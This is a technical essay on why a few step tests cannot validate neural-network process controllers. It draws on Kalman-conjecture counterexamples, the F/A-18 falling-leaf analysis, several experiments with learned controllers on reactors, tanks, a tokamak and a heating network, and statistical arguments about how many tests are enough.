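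The same mechanism applies to neural policies. When a loop moves along some path, a small deviation from that path obeys a linear equation whose matrix contains the policy's Jacobian at the current state. The Jacobian, and therefore the matrix, changes as the state moves. Checking that the eigenvalues are stable at each state along the path is then a series of frozen analyses, with the weakness just described. The engineer also can't run most of these checks as tests, because the loop will not stay at a state that isn't an operating point.

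The theorem's guarantee is harder to apply to a neural policy. It was written for parameters such as an aircraft's dynamic pressure, which usually change more slowly than the controller reacts. A neural policy's gain depends on the state itself, which changes as fast as the loop does. With tanh units, the gain's rate of change is bounded, so the theorem can apply if the bound is low enough. With ReLUs, the Jacobian jumps at region boundaries, so no finite $L$ exists. Shamma and Athans use another result that permits jumps and guarantees stability if the matrix always stays within a distance $k$ of one fixed stable matrix and $mk$ is less than $\lambda$. For the values in the example, $k$ would have to be below 0.094, so the policy's gain could hardly vary.

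### The Kalman conjecture

In the examples so far, something outside the loop was moving. A loop can also defeat frozen analysis with no outside influence at all.

In 1957 Rudolf Kalman considered a linear plant with a controller whose output depends only on the current measurement, through a fixed curve $u = -\varphi(y)$. He conjectured that if such a loop is stable with every constant gain between 0 and $k$, it is also stable with every curve whose slope stays between 0 and $k$. If this were true, an engineer could prove the loop stable by finding the steepest and flattest parts of the curve and checking the linear loops for the gains between them.

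The conjecture is false. Researchers have been constructing counterexamples since the 1960s, and for sampled loops a plant with only two state variables is enough. Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, give a systematic way to find them. One of their plants is

$$y_{t+1} = 1.8\,y_t - 0.81\,y_{t-1} + u_t.$$

With a constant gain this loop is stable from 0 up to 3.61.

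Their method starts from the oscillation and works back to the controller. They choose a sampled sine wave as the controller's output and calculate the plant's response, which is a sine wave of the same period with a different size and timing. This gives a list of measurements, each paired with the output the controller must produce for it. If a curve with slopes between 0 and $k$ can pass through all the pairs, that curve is a controller that keeps the oscillation going. Such a curve exists only if the delay between the two waves is close to half a period.

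For this plant, a curve with slopes no higher than 1.3028373 sustains an oscillation with a period of seven samples. An established method proves that the loop is stable for every curve with slopes up to 1.3028317, so no oscillating curve can have a much lower maximum slope. When the slope limit is between 1.303 and 3.61, every constant gain up to the limit gives a stable loop, but some curves within the limit cause oscillation. The same construction also refuted the conjecture for all six examples in an earlier study.

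### A hidden oscillation that can be checked by hand

A slightly steeper curve makes the oscillation robust and the numbers simple. The following controller adapts Seiler and Carrasco's construction for a period of six samples. For measurements above zero it is

$$u = -2y + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y-1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y-3) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y-4),$$

and below zero it is the mirror image. The controller's gain is 2 up to a measurement of 1, zero from 1 to 3, 2 again from 3 to 4, and zero beyond that. As a constant gain, either value would give a stable loop, as would anything in between. For all gains above 0 and up to 2, deviations even fade at the same rate, 10 percent per sample.

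Suppose an engineer starts the loop at rest and applies a load step of 0.5, which adds 0.5 to every new measurement. The measurement rings for a while, then settles at 0.249. A load of 1 exactly doubles every value in this trace, because the measurement never goes above 1. The engineer might retune the loop because of the ringing, but neither trace shows any sign of instability.

Now let the loop start at rest again and apply a load of 2.85 for one sample, 1.19 for the next, and none after that. The loop settles into this cycle:

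| Sample in cycle | Measurement | Controller output | Local gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.85 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.32 | −4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.47 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2.85 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | −4.32 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | −1.47 | 2 | 0 |

The next measurement is 2.85 again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With any constant gain between 0 and 2, the disturbance from the same two loads would die away.

The table also shows where the energy comes from. This controller pushes downward with 2 both when the measurement passes 2.85 on the way up and when it passes 1.47 on the way down. A controller with a constant gain of 1 would push downward with 2.85 and 1.47 at those points. Compared with the constant gain, this controller therefore brakes less on the way up and accelerates more on the way down.

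A little noise does not end the oscillation. All six measurements lie on flat parts of the curve, where a small deviation doesn't change the controller's output. The deviation therefore fades as it would in the plant without control, and the loop returns to the cycle. Mathematicians call such an oscillation *hidden* because starting near the operating point never leads to it.

This result applies directly to neural policies, since the controller in the example is a network with six ReLUs and a direct linear term. Seiler and Carrasco's own curves also consist of straight pieces, so a ReLU network can represent them exactly. An engineer who computed the example controller's Jacobian at every possible measurement would find only 0 and 2, both harmless as constant gains. The oscillation depends on the offsets, which the Jacobian leaves out. However, the example shows only that such a policy exists.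 Nobody obtained it by training, and it doesn't show how often training produces one like it.

### What linear analysis missed in the F/A-18

Limited regions of attraction have caused trouble in real aircraft as well as in textbook examples. From the early 1980s, pilots of the United States Navy's F/A-18 Hornet fighters sometimes lost control in a motion called the falling leaf. The aircraft rolls and yaws from side to side while its *angle of attack* (the angle at which the air meets the wings) swings by tens of degrees. In 2001 the Navy and Boeing revised the flight control law, mainly by feeding back the *sideslip* (the angle at which the aircraft slides sideways through the air) and its rate of change. Flight tests on the Super Hornet, a similar aircraft, showed that the revised law suppresses the motion.

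Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas (2011) compared the two laws in a pair of papers titled *Susceptibility of F/A-18 Flight Controllers to the Falling-Leaf Mode*, one on linear analysis and one on nonlinear analysis. They report that the falling leaf went undetected during extensive validation before the aircraft entered service, and that engineers often attribute this to the difficulty of modelling the aerodynamics. They wanted to know whether the standard practice of linear analysis at many steady flight conditions, supplemented by simulations, could have detected the problem.

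The linear paper linearized a model of the aircraft at eight such conditions, with bank angles from 0 to 35 degrees, and calculated how much the gain or timing of each control channel could change before the loop became unstable. At the condition with the smallest margins, the gain of the rudder channel could rise 11-fold with the original law and 10.6-fold with the revised one, while the usual requirement is a factor of 2. The *phase margin*, which measures how much extra delay a loop tolerates as a fraction of an oscillation, was 69 degrees for the original law and 70 for the revised one in the same channel, against a requirement of 45. By these measures, both laws were excellent and almost equally robust.

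A more advanced linear method, which calculates the smallest model error that could make the linear loop unstable, did find a difference. When the errors could mix the channels, so that an aileron command also acted partly like a rudder command, the original law tolerated errors of up to 0.54 and the revised law up to 0.82 in coordinated turns, where the aircraft does not slip sideways. When each channel could have only its own error, the original law did slightly better, with 0.97 against 0.87. Linear analysis could rank the two laws correctly if the engineer chose the right kind of error, but it gave no sign that either law was prone to loss of control.

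In the nonlinear paper, Chakraborty and colleagues estimated how far the aircraft could be from a steady turn at a 35-degree bank and still return to it. They looked for the largest ellipsoid, an oval region in seven dimensions, that contained only such starting states. They proved that one size was safe for the simplified model, and used two million simulations per control law to find a size that was certainly too large.

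| | Original law | Revised law |
|---|---|---|
| Gain margin, rudder channel | 11 | 10.6 |
| Phase margin, rudder channel | 69° | 70° |
| Largest sideslip in the ellipsoid | 14° to 15° | 21° to 24° |

The safe ellipsoid for the revised law has 14.3 times the volume of the one for the original law, but is only 46 percent wider in each of the seven dimensions. Still, the two laws differ clearly in this measure and hardly at all in their classical margins.

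In the same paper, Chakraborty and colleagues also calculated the safe region from the quadratic measure that the linearization supplies, the same kind of $V$ as in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem. For the original law, this region reaches a sideslip of only 0.7 degrees, a twentieth of what the better proof allows. So even with the full nonlinear equations, an engineer gets a guarantee of little practical use from the linearization.

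The comparison has weaknesses. Public aerodynamic data for sideslip were lacking. The data for angle of attack covered at most 0 to 60 degrees, but the revised law's ellipsoid extends to about 72. The proof also ignored the limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces can move. But in simulations with a fuller model that included them, the nearest unstable starting state was still much farther from the turn with the revised law than with the original. The researchers already knew which law had solved the problem, so the study does not show that an engineer in 1980 would have interpreted the numbers correctly.

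The F/A-18 case is only an analogy for neural policies, because both control laws were linear in the simplified form that Chakraborty and colleagues analyzed, and the nonlinearity came from the aircraft. It therefore gives no evidence on how large a trained policy's region of attraction tends to be. But a loop with any kind of controller can have large gain margins and a small region of attraction.

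The earlier ReLU policy is another example. Its gain near the operating point is 0.8, and the linearized loop stays stable until that gain is multiplied by 2.75 or divided by 4. Both margins exceed the usual factor of 2. The weight $c$, which sets the gain at larger deviations, changes the region of attraction but not these margins.

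## What experiments with learned process controllers have shown

The failing policies in the last two sections were worked examples with hand-picked weights, so they prove that such failures can happen but not that training produces them. Showing that requires experiments on trained policies. None of the researchers below set out to measure how well a few step tests predict later behaviour, but most compared one policy under familiar and less familiar conditions, which bears on the same question.

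### Setpoints inside and outside the training range

In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) simulated a stirred reactor in which substance A turns into the product B, which then reacts to form C. The controller regulates the concentration of B by adjusting the coolant temperature, and the liquid volume by adjusting the inlet flow.

One study compared a PID controller with fixed gains, a plain neural network that sets the coolant temperature and flow directly, and a hybrid in which a smaller network sets the gains of a PID controller at every sample. The hybrid is in effect a gain schedule learned through training instead of taken from an engineer's table.

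Training covered setpoints for B from 0.1 to 0.8 mol/m³. The test schedule went from 0.075 to 0.45 to 0.75. The first setpoint is 0.025 below the training range, less than 4 percent of the range's width. The second lies between the training setpoints 0.4 and 0.55, and the third was a training setpoint. The score penalizes squared errors and control effort, so values closer to zero are better. The hybrid scored −1.33, the fixed PID controller −1.77 and the plain network −2.08.

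Bloor and colleagues attribute the plain network's low score to poor tracking at 0.075. That is plausible, but each score covers the whole schedule, so they don't show how much worse the network did outside its range than inside it. Bloor and colleagues also call the hybrid's advantage over PID in this test marginal.

In another experiment, they found that a learned controller can also perform poorly under a condition between those it was trained on. They trained both networks with unmeasured steps in the feed concentration of A to 1.5, 1.6 or 1.9 mol/m³, and tested them with a step to 1.75. The plain network tracked the setpoint poorly before and after the step, and scored −1.76 against −1.38 for the hybrid. This is probably because the plain network has no integral term, so it cannot remove a steady error from an unmeasured cause.

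When the schedule included a setpoint as high as 0.88, the hybrid also became unstable (score −4.04), as did the fixed PID controller (−6.81). This happened because heating the reactor raises the concentration of B only up to a point. Above a coolant temperature of about 390 K, the second reaction consumes B much faster. The plant's gain falls to zero where the concentration peaks and changes sign beyond the peak, so a controller with a large positive gain then acts in the wrong direction.

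An engineer could have foreseen the PID controller's failure from the reactor's steady-state curve, just as with the curved valve. For the hybrid, the engineer would also need to know which gains the network chooses near 0.88. In the simulation, the network kept them large and positive, which a step test at 0.75 would not have revealed.

Bloor and colleagues then retrained the hybrid on a range that included the peak. It learned to lower its gain there, stayed stable and scored −2.07. Because the test now lay inside the training range, this result shows that wider training helps, but not how the new policy would behave outside that range.

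These results all come from 2024 work on one simulated reactor. Researchers have since continued to combine networks with conventional controllers. In the 2026 batch-process work described earlier, a network and an established controller jointly determine the control action while the network is learning.

### How often a few tests would miss the failures

An older experiment, reported in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control* (Bo, Yin and Liu, 2023), included enough test runs to estimate the risk. It simulated a reactor that produces heat and has two state variables, concentration and temperature. The policy sets the coolant temperature between 285 and 315 K and has to keep the reactor temperature between 345 and 355 K.

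From some states, no sequence of permitted coolant temperatures can do this. From every state in a *control invariant set*, some permitted action keeps the next state in the set, so a good enough controller can keep the reactor there forever. Bo and colleagues calculated the largest such set from the reactor's equations. They counted a run as a failure if the policy let the state leave the set within 200 samples.

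Twenty policies trained with the same settings were each tested from 10,000 starting states. Their failure rates ranged from 0.02 to 13.90 percent, with an average of 8.42 percent. Because the rates varied this much, an engineer who retrains a policy cannot assume that the old policy's test results apply to the new one.

The policy from the first run failed from 791 of the 10,000 starting states, or 7.91 percent. Suppose an engineer had tested it from a few states drawn at random from the same collection. The chance that every test succeeds is

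$$0.9209^5 \approx 0.66 \quad\text{for five tests}, \qquad 0.9209^{10} \approx 0.44 \quad\text{for ten}.$$

So five tests would have missed the problem two times out of three, and ten tests nearly half the time. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other policies.

| Policy | Failure rate | Five tests all pass | Ten tests all pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12, the worst | 13.90% | 47% | 22% |
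| Run 1 | 7.91% | 66% | 44% |
| Run 5 | 2.25% | 89% | 80% |
| Run 1 after further training | 0.02% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A policy that fails once in 44 starts is therefore likely to pass ten tests, as is one that fails once in 5,000. Ordinary step tests might distinguish them even less well, because they begin at settled operating points. The failure rates alone do not show where the failures lie, but if they lie near the edge of the set, no small step from a settled operating point would reach them.

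The last row comes from a second phase of training. Bo and colleagues ran the policy from run 1 with a supervisor that used the reactor's equations to predict the next state before applying each action. If the predicted state was outside the set, the program trained the policy further on that state. If this did not help, it took a safe action from a backup table. With this protection, the state never left the set in 10,000 runs. They then tested the further-trained policy on the original 10,000 starting states, and it failed from two of them.

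The later policy succeeded from all but two of the same starting states, so at least 789 of the first policy's 791 failures were due to that policy, not to starting states that no controller could have recovered from.

The simulation had no model error, so the supervisor's predictions were always right. The study does not report whether the second phase of training used the same starting states as the final test. If it did, the 0.02 percent result looks better than it should. Training without the supervisor for five times as many trials helped less, reducing the average failure rate from 8.42 to 4.84 percent. A simpler form of protection, described below, has since run on a real heating network.

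### Policies that carried over to other plants

The water-tank policies of Zhang and colleagues, also from 2023, had better results. The simulated tanks used for training varied in pump strength by a factor of 2.4 and in the relative size of each outlet by a factor of 1.6. The researchers then froze a policy and tested it on 500 versions of the tank, with five setpoints each. It tracked the setpoints well on all of them, although on some the level oscillated before it settled. Policies from five separate training runs also responded in much the same way, unlike the 20 reactor policies.

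The policies then worked on a real pair of tanks without retraining. They reached the setpoints even after the researchers opened a drain from the upper tank, which none of the simulations had included. Integral action explains this well, since a leak acts as a load disturbance.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulated tests on a much harder process, the neutralization of waste water with acid. Its gain varies strongly with pH, and the researchers say PID cannot control it well. The learned policy again reached the setpoints on 500 versions of the process, with some overshoot.

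These are good results for a learned policy, from far more tests than a power-station engineer would run. But the 500 versions came from the same ranges as the training versions, so they test the policy between its training conditions better than outside them. The leak did differ from the training conditions, but it was only one case. Zhang and colleagues also leave closed-loop stability as an open theoretical question.

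Integral action appears again in a recent experiment on a tokamak, a nuclear fusion device that uses magnetic fields to confine a hot, electrically charged gas, called plasma, in a ring-shaped chamber. When the plasma is stretched vertically, any displacement up or down grows by itself, so a controller has to keep correcting it by changing the voltage on a coil. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a neural policy for this task on a simulation they had reconstructed from one plasma pulse.

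Xing and colleagues added an external integral term and applied the same policy, without retuning, to simulations of four pulses, including the one used in training. In each simulation, the setpoint rose from zero to 50 mm, stayed there and returned to zero, all within a quarter of a second. The largest error in the table is the greatest distance between the plasma and the moving setpoint. They call this overshoot, but it is not the percentage overshoot of a step test.

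| Pulse | Time to settle within 5 mm | Largest error | Typical (RMS) coil voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16911 | 10 ms | 6.2 mm | 11.9 V |
| 17287 | 15 ms | 30.8 mm | 23.5 V |
| 16235 | 19 ms | 36.8 mm | 30.3 V |
| 17567 (training) | 14 ms | 48.3 mm | 33.1 V |

The policy followed the setpoint on all four plants, but the quality of its response varied widely. An engineer who had tested it only on pulse 16911 would have recorded an error of at most 6.2 mm and had no reason to expect one nearly eight times as large.

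But this spread is weak evidence against the policy. The largest error occurred on the plant used in training, so a failure to generalize can't explain it. On pulse 16235, the policy's largest error was 36.8 mm with or without the integral term, and an ordinary PID controller's was almost the same, at 37.9 mm. The largest error probably arises in the first milliseconds, from an initial offset that no controller can remove at once. If so, the plant determined most of the spread.

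Xing and colleagues also designed a linear quadratic regulator for the training plant. This linear controller minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. On pulse 16235, it never settled within 5 mm without an integral term, but it did with one. The neural policy settled within 5 mm even without its integral term. A linear controller can therefore also fail to transfer to a changed plant, as with the curved valve, and the missing integral term mattered more here than whether the controller was linear or neural.

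### Conditions that keep changing

In the four simulated pulses, the plant was linear at each moment, but its coefficients changed every 10 milliseconds to follow the original pulse. The simulations therefore included changes in the plant's dynamics, but only those that occurred in these four pulses.

In experiments on the real machine, the policy took over from the usual PID controller in more than ten pulses and remained stable for its allotted time. For seven of these pulses, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the policy. The average error was typically 1 to 5 mm for both, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. The comparison covered quiet conditions, with a constant setpoint and a nearly steady plasma current.

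In one pulse, the policy held the plasma steady for 100 milliseconds, then stayed in charge for another 100 while the plasma current ramped down. Although the policy was frozen, its good performance in the first interval did not predict its performance in the second, when the plasma drifted away from the setpoint and its oscillation grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to the change in the plant. They did not run PID through the same interval, so PID might have had the same difficulty.

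Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison between steady and changing conditions in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a cooled reactor whose feed temperature fluctuates at random around 66 °C, with a standard deviation of 2.8 °C. One neural network learned the best valve opening from steady-state data, calculated with the feed temperature held constant. Another learned by reinforcement while the temperature fluctuated. In both cases, a PI controller kept the valve close to the opening the network calculated.

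At constant feed temperatures, the valve opening set by the network trained on steady states almost matched the calculated optimum over nearly the whole range. But under fluctuating temperatures, the network trained on fluctuations did better. Its average score was −0.84, against −0.90 for the steady-state network, and the variance of its score was about half as large. The steady-state network's output also moved up and down about ten times as much for the same measurements.

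The steady-state network lost about 7 percent in average score but still did far better than a conventional controller with one fixed temperature setpoint, which scored −3.23. However, its frozen tests looked almost flawless and did not reveal the valve's unsteady movement. The reinforcement-learning policy was trained and tested on the same kind of fluctuation. Zhuo and colleagues leave simultaneous disturbances and multiple operating conditions to later work, so it is not known how this policy would respond if, for example, the average feed temperature moved to 80 °C.

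### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

Most of the numbers so far come from simulation. A simulated test can be long and varied, but it only shows how the controller behaves with the simulated plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when a policy moved from a simulated plant to the real one.

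The plant is a heating network in a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. It has a gas boiler, a heat store and two units that produce both heat and electricity. Every three minutes, the policy decides which of them run and at which of a few preset levels. Conventional lower-level controllers still handle the pumps, valves and temperatures. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range, the factory's usual rule-based controller takes over until the temperature is back in range. This fallback acts only after the measured temperature has crossed a limit, whereas the supervisor in the reactor simulation acted on predicted states.

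The researchers had calibrated the simulation with measurements from the factory. In a two-day check, its electricity total was within 6 percent of the measured total, and its gas total was within 5 percent. The table compares the policy with the rule-based controller.

| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, policy | Factory, rules | Factory, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
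| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of the heat-and-power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

Longer runs are better because frequent starts wear out the machines. In 90 simulated days, the policy did better than the rules on four of the five measures. In three real days, it did better on only one, emissions, and by little more than 1 percent. The supply temperature result changed most. The policy's shortfall was slightly smaller than that of the rules in simulation, but three times as large in the factory.

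The policy did remain operationally stable, and its results on the other measures were close to those of the rule-based controller. However, the trial lasted only three days. The researchers controlled the heat demand and the factory's mode of operation, but the two controllers started with different temperatures in the stores, which may explain part of the difference. The trial also does not compare the policy with linear control, because the rules switch equipment on and off at fixed limits.

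But even 90 days of simulation did not predict how the two controllers would rank on the real plant. The calibration had checked total energy use over two days, and a simulation can get that total nearly right while being wrong about how quickly a tank cools or a unit starts. In the earlier pendulum simulations, the performance of a fixed policy also changed with the plant.

The tank and tokamak policies performed better than the Darmstadt policy after the same move to real equipment. One difference is that they had to hold a single variable at a setpoint, with feedback that could correct for errors in the model. The Darmstadt policy had to trade off costs, wear and temperature over many hours, without forecasts of demand or prices. The difference in results may therefore be due to the task as much as to the quality of the training.

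### Reinforcement learning in commercial plants

Industrial companies have meanwhile gone ahead with learned controllers. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written summary on a French news site, describes a trial by Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of plant control systems. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, a reinforcement-learning controller operated two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant officially adopted the controller in March 2023, and the steam needed to hold the column's liquid level was 40 percent lower than under manual operation.

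Thirty-five days on a working column are much stronger evidence than a simulation of the same length, because the controller had to handle the plant's real valves, sensors and disturbances. But the number of operating conditions the trial tested depends on how often they changed. If the feed changed only once a week, for example, the controller met five feed conditions in 840 hours. The trial ran in winter, so it did not test the controller in a hot summer, when cooling water is warmer. It is also unclear from the reported figures how much the feed flow, feed composition and setpoints varied, or whether operators ever had to step in.

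The 40 percent saving was measured against people adjusting the valves by hand, so it does not show whether a well-tuned linear controller would have saved as much. An average saving is also a poor measure of rare failures. The reactor policy that failed from 7.91 percent of its starting states succeeded from the other 92 percent, so its average performance would have looked good.

In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that it and the Saudi oil company Aramco had commissioned several autonomous control agents at a major gas facility. Both companies had therefore judged the agents ready for service, but an engineer at another plant cannot tell from this which gas flows and compositions the agents have handled, or what takes over if conditions fall outside that range.

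Learned controllers are now available off the shelf. Yokogawa began selling version R7.02 of its main control system, with AI functions as standard, on 19 November 2026, according to its press release *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA adds that the learned controller runs in the same hardware as the plant's ordinary loops and that operators monitor it from their usual screens, as they would a PID controller. An engineer who sees the two side by side may be tempted to accept both after the same few step tests.

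## What a local test establishes and how many are needed

When the exchanger's PID controller passes a step test, the engineer can predict its response to other steps, to the extent that the plant is linear. Passing the same test shows only that the tested version of the neural policy met the criterion at that operating point, after a change of that size, direction and speed, with the plant in its condition at the time. The test record should include all of these details.

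| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | version 14, weights frozen, checksum of the file |
| Operating point | outlet 50 °C, incoming flow 100 litres a minute, sea water 20 °C, valve 46 percent open |
| Starting state | settled for 30 minutes |
| Change | setpoint up by 2 °C in one jump, held for 40 minutes |
| Plant condition | surfaces cleaned 12 days earlier, valve serviced in March |
| Criterion | overshoot below 20 percent, within 0.1 °C of the setpoint after 15 minutes |
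| Result | overshoot 9 percent, settled in 8 minutes, passed |
| States visited | outlet 50.0 to 52.2 °C, valve 38 to 46 percent open |

The last row shows the limits of the evidence. The outlet stayed between 50 and 52.2 °C, so the trace gives no evidence of how the policy behaves at 48 °C or 55 °C. The speed of the change needs an entry because a nonlinear loop can pass with a slow ramp and fail with a sudden jump to the same setpoint. The jump immediately creates a large error, which can take the policy into a region where its gain is different.

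### When the record stops applying

The record applies only while the policy's weights stay the same. Retraining changes them, and as with the 20 reactor policies described earlier, the new policy may behave very differently even with identical training settings. A checksum, a short code computed from the weights file, lets the engineer confirm that the installed policy is the one in the record.

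The result of a local test also stops applying when the hardware changes. A valve with a different characteristic, a recalibrated thermometer or a longer delay between measurement and action changes the loop, even if the policy stays the same. Dirt and wear also change the loop, but gradually, so it is not obvious when to repeat the test.

A PID controller's test record also becomes outdated when someone replaces the valve, but one new test can replace it. If only the valve's slope has changed, the engineer can calculate the effect from the gain margin. The neural policy's records from all operating points become outdated together, and no single new test can replace them all.

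### Comparing steps of different sizes

An engineer can learn a little more by repeating the test with a different step size. Suppose the engineer doubles the trace of a 2 °C step and compares it with the trace of a 4 °C step, and the temperature readings are off by up to 0.05 °C. Doubling the trace also doubles its error, so the two curves can differ by up to 0.15 °C even if the loop is linear. If they differ by 0.5 °C, and a repeat of the 2 °C step shows that the plant has not changed, the loop is nonlinear somewhere along the path.

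Such a mismatch is not in itself a failure. The engineer can find out whether the policy or the plant caused it by running the recorded measurements through a copy of the network and checking how the network's local gain changed along each trace.

A match proves little, since the earlier policy with two ReLUs passed this check and then diverged under a slightly larger load. The tanh policy's 2.6 percent mismatch would be about 0.1 °C on a 4 °C step, which would be too small to detect with the noise assumed here.

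### Counting a grid

Testing across the whole operating range can take years. Suppose five variables affect the exchanger's behaviour: the setpoint, the flow and temperature of the incoming stream, the sea temperature and the amount of dirt on the surfaces. Five levels of each give $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations. Testing upward and downward steps of two sizes at each combination requires 12,500 tests. If each test takes two hours, including the time to reach the operating point and settle there, they take 25,000 hours in total, or almost three years of continuous testing.

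In a linear loop, a sixth input adds one test. Here, a sixth variable multiplies the number of tests by five, to 62,500.

The results would also go out of date before the programme ended, because over three years the valve would wear and someone would probably retrain the policy. The engineer cannot set the sea temperature or the amount of dirt, so many tests would have to wait until the right conditions occurred together.

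Changing one variable at a time takes far fewer tests. It requires 21 conditions, one at the centre of all the ranges and four more for each variable. Four tests at each condition make 84 tests, or one week. But these tests leave out most combinations of the variables. Suppose the flow $f$ and the sea temperature $s$ are each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the policy contains the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(f + s - 1.5)$. At all 21 operating points, at least one of the two is at its central value of 0.5, so their sum is at most 1.5 and the unit outputs zero. The unit switches on only when both variables are high, as in a warm summer with high production. Such conditions make up an eighth of the combined range of $f$ and $s$, and the tests place no limit on the unit's effect there.

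### What live tests can still check

Most of the tests therefore have to run in simulation. At ten seconds each on one processor, 12,500 simulated tests take about 35 hours. Real trials are also scarce in robotics, which *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) attributes to cost, time, safety limits and hardware wear, while simulated trials are cheap and plentiful.

Government cybersecurity agencies recommend a similar order of testing in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They advise operators to start on equipment built for testing, continue on more realistic systems outside production, and only then move to the working plant. The middle stage can include *hardware-in-the-loop* testing, in which, for example, the real control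 computer runs the policy and a simulator replaces the plant.

A few live tests can check the simulator, although they can't cover the whole operating range. The engineer runs the same step on the plant and in simulation and compares the two traces. Good operating points for this are those where the policy passed in simulation by a small but safe margin, because simulator errors matter most there. Live tests also reveal installation mistakes, such as a reversed sign or an extra delay, and show whether the switch back to the old controller works. Before these tests, the engineer can run the policy in *shadow mode*, where it calculates actions while the existing controller operates the valve, so strange outputs do no harm. Shadow mode does not test the closed loop, because the policy's actions don't reach the plant.

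*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of real and simulated runs to correct the simulator's average. In a simple version of the method, suppose the policy's average score over 5,000 simulated conditions is 0.92, and the engineer repeats 20 of those conditions, chosen at random, on the plant. If the real scores average 0.03 lower than the simulated scores for the same 20 conditions, the corrected estimate is 0.89.

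The precision depends mainly on how much the 20 differences vary. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the scores but only 0.05 for the differences, the 20 pairs are about as informative as 320 live tests without a simulator. If the simulator is poor, the differences vary as much as the scores and the advantage disappears.

The result is still an average, which is not much help with rare failures. If a policy scores 0.95 under 99 percent of conditions and zero under the rest, its average is 0.94, and the chance that 20 random pairs include no failing condition is 82 percent. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, note that averaging a small number of real runs is inefficient when the scores have a long tail, with a few runs scoring very differently from the rest. Their own method uses simulators to get more information from each real run, but it too gives bounds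 on the average. Those bounds remain valid if the tester looks at the results after every run and stops when they are precise enough.

### Filling the gaps between tests

Even a grid of 12,500 simulated tests leaves the conditions between grid points untested. To infer from one passed test that nearby conditions would also pass, the engineer has to assume a limit on how fast performance can change as conditions change.

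Let $J$ be the largest error in a test divided by the largest error allowed, so that the policy passes if $J$ is at most 1. The margin is $m = 1 - J$. Scale every operating variable to run from 0 to 1, and define the distance between two conditions as the difference in whichever variable differs most. Suppose that $J$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. (Mathematicians call $L$ a *Lipschitz constant*.) At a distance $r$ from a passed test, $J$ is then at most

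$$1 - m + L\,r,$$

which stays within the limit as long as $r \le m/L$.

With $m = 0.2$ and $L = 4$, the radius is 0.05. Each passed test covers a box with sides of 0.1, and ten boxes span the range of each variable. Covering five variables therefore takes $10^5 = 100{,}000$ tests for one size and direction of step. At two hours each, they would take 23 years. If the limit $L$ applies to straight-line distance instead, each passed test covers only a ball that fits inside the box, and the engineer needs at least 600,000 tests.

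Larger margins quickly reduce the number of tests needed. If every test passed with a margin of 0.4, the boxes would be twice as wide, and 3,125 tests would cover the range. The five-level grid has that many combinations, and it would cover the range if its levels were at the centres of the boxes: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

$L$ is hard to find. Tests show only that it is at least as large as the steepest change between tested conditions. For example, the earlier ReLU policy's deviation settled at 0.5 under a load of 0.3 and at 1.0 under a load of 0.6, a rise of 1.67 per unit of load. If deviations of up to 1.5 are acceptable, the policy passed the test at 0.6 with 0.5 to spare. If $L$ were only 1.67, this pass would cover loads up to 0.9.

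But the loop diverges at a load of 0.7. After 30 samples the deviation there is 14.3, so between loads of 0.6 and 0.7 it rises by 133 per unit of load, 80 times the estimate. This rate keeps growing if the engineer records for longer, because the loop at 0.6 has settled while the deviation at 0.7 continues to grow. No finite $L$ holds over a range that includes a boundary between settling and diverging. The engineer therefore needs a limit on this rate from another source, such as an analysis of the plant and policy together, before using the covering argument.

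### What 299 passes prove

An engineer who can accept a small failure rate doesn't need $L$. Instead, the engineer draws test conditions at random from a distribution that represents the expected service. If the policy fails in a fraction $p$ of that distribution, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1 percent and 299 tests, this is

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

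A policy that fails at least 1 percent of the time has less than a 5 percent chance of passing 299 tests in a row. So if a policy passes all 299, the engineer can state with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 percent. The number of tests needed is the same for five variables or fifty. At two hours each, 299 tests take 25 days.

Running 299 random tests is much better than running ten at finding bad policies. The reactor policy that failed from 2.25 percent of its starting states had an 80 percent chance of passing ten random tests, but it would pass 299 only about once in 900 attempts.

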